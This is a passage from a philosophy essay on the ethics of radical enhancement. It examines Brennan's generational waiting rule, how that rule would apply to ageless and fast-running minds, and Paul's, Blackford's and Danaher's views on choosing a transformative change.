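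Brennan's plan avoids the personal loss because people die and children who haven't yet formed attachments take their place, not because the change is slow. If one person lived through all ten steps, they could end up as detached from their early life as someone who had changed overnight. By the same reasoning, parents could give a child a radical enhancement before birth without waiting ten generations, because the child would have no earlier self to become detached from.

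The better reasons for waiting a generation between sets of enhancements concern society. Parents and children would still have enough in common to understand each other. Scientists could look for harmful effects before the next set, and the public could decide whether to continue. But a generation might not give scientists enough time. If sets came 25 years apart, a fault that appeared at age 60 would be discovered only after younger people had received two more sets.

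### What counts as a generation

Brennan's plan depends on people dying and new ones growing up, so it isn't clear how it would apply to minds that don't age. Suppose a person may gain at most 15 IQ points over a baseline measured once, in early childhood. The gain could average up to 0.19 points a year over 80 years, but only 0.015 over 1,000 years. The rule would limit the total gain of someone who never died, but they could make that gain at any speed.

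Remeasuring the baseline after each enhancement would remove that ceiling. An ageless person could then become radically enhanced through a long series of moderate steps. But they might also lose their attachments one at a time, like Davies's political couple. Brennan's wording leaves open whether researchers could reset the baseline this way.

For fast minds, the effect of the rule depends on which clock measures the 25 years.

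| Speed-up | Subjective time in 25 calendar years | Calendar time for 25 subjective years | Calendar time for ten such steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 years | 25 years | 250 years |
| 1,000 | 25,000 years | 9 days | 3 months |
| 1 million | 25 million years | 13 minutes | 2 hours 12 minutes |

If the limit is measured in calendar time, a mind running a thousand times faster would experience a wait about five times as long as recorded history for each moderate improvement. That would be hard to justify if the purpose was to let the mind get used to its new abilities. Subjective time fits that purpose better, but it would let a society of fast minds complete ten such improvements in three calendar months. Its members might still understand one another, but their relatives at ordinary speed would see them become radically enhanced in that time, creating the kind of divided society that Brennan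 hopes to avoid. A limit meant to protect relations between fast and slow people therefore has to use calendar time.

### Choosing what nobody can yet imagine

Agar asks people to judge radical enhancement by their present values, but they may not know enough about it to do so. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say they love it, but they can't explain why to a human. You can't compare their life with yours, because nobody can know what being a vampire is like without becoming one. Your friends' advice is also suspect, since they now have the preferences of vampires.

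Paul thinks some real choices have the same structure. Her examples include whether to have a first child and whether a person deaf from birth should get a cochlear implant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that these experiences teach people something they could learn only by having them, and change their central preferences and goals. Radical enhancement would probably have both effects.

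Paul concludes that we should make such choices by asking whether we want to discover who we'll become. Someone who does could reasonably choose enhancement based on their present values, while someone who doesn't could just as reasonably refuse, no matter how happy the enhanced people seemed.

Smaller steps make the problem easier but don't remove it. The encyclopedia gives the example of falling in love. Coffee with a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, and neither does the dinner that follows, but after several decades together a couple may have changed in ways they could never have imagined. The encyclopedia also reports the philosopher Kind's reply that someone with a good enough imagination could work up gradually from babysitting to imagining parenthood. This reply is less convincing for a new sense, because nobody has a similar experience to start from.

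A person who enhances themselves in small steps can make a fresh decision before each one, but each step may also change the values they use for the next decision. They might approve every step and still end up with a result they would have rejected at the start. In that case, Agar's rule gives different answers depending on whether they apply it once, at the beginning, or again at every step.

Blackford argues that present values already allow for some revision. Agar's conclusion would follow easily if people wanted their values never to change, but most don't. They choose to become parents, doctors or soldiers, knowing that they will come to care about different things.

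Blackford still thinks radical enhancement calls for more caution than these ordinary choices. He borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure. A medical student aspires to a role they have seen other people fill, while a young American who travels round Europe to "find herself" is on an adventure with no definite goal. Radical enhancement would be a risky adventure, because nobody has experienced it and there are no role models. Blackford therefore recommends starting with moderate enhancement and reassessing repeatedly. Unlike Brennan, he doesn't propose a waiting time, and he is open to removing many human limits over relatively few generations.

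His reason for caution would weaken once some people had gone ahead. Danaher similarly says that the first person to make the change could guide the next, in place of Agar's missing posthuman parents. Others would have to observe the pioneers long enough to learn from them, but this would take little calendar time if the pioneers were fast minds. An enhanced copy of the person choosing would be a better guide than a stranger because it would have started with the same values. But it would describe its new life using its new values, as Paul's vampires do.
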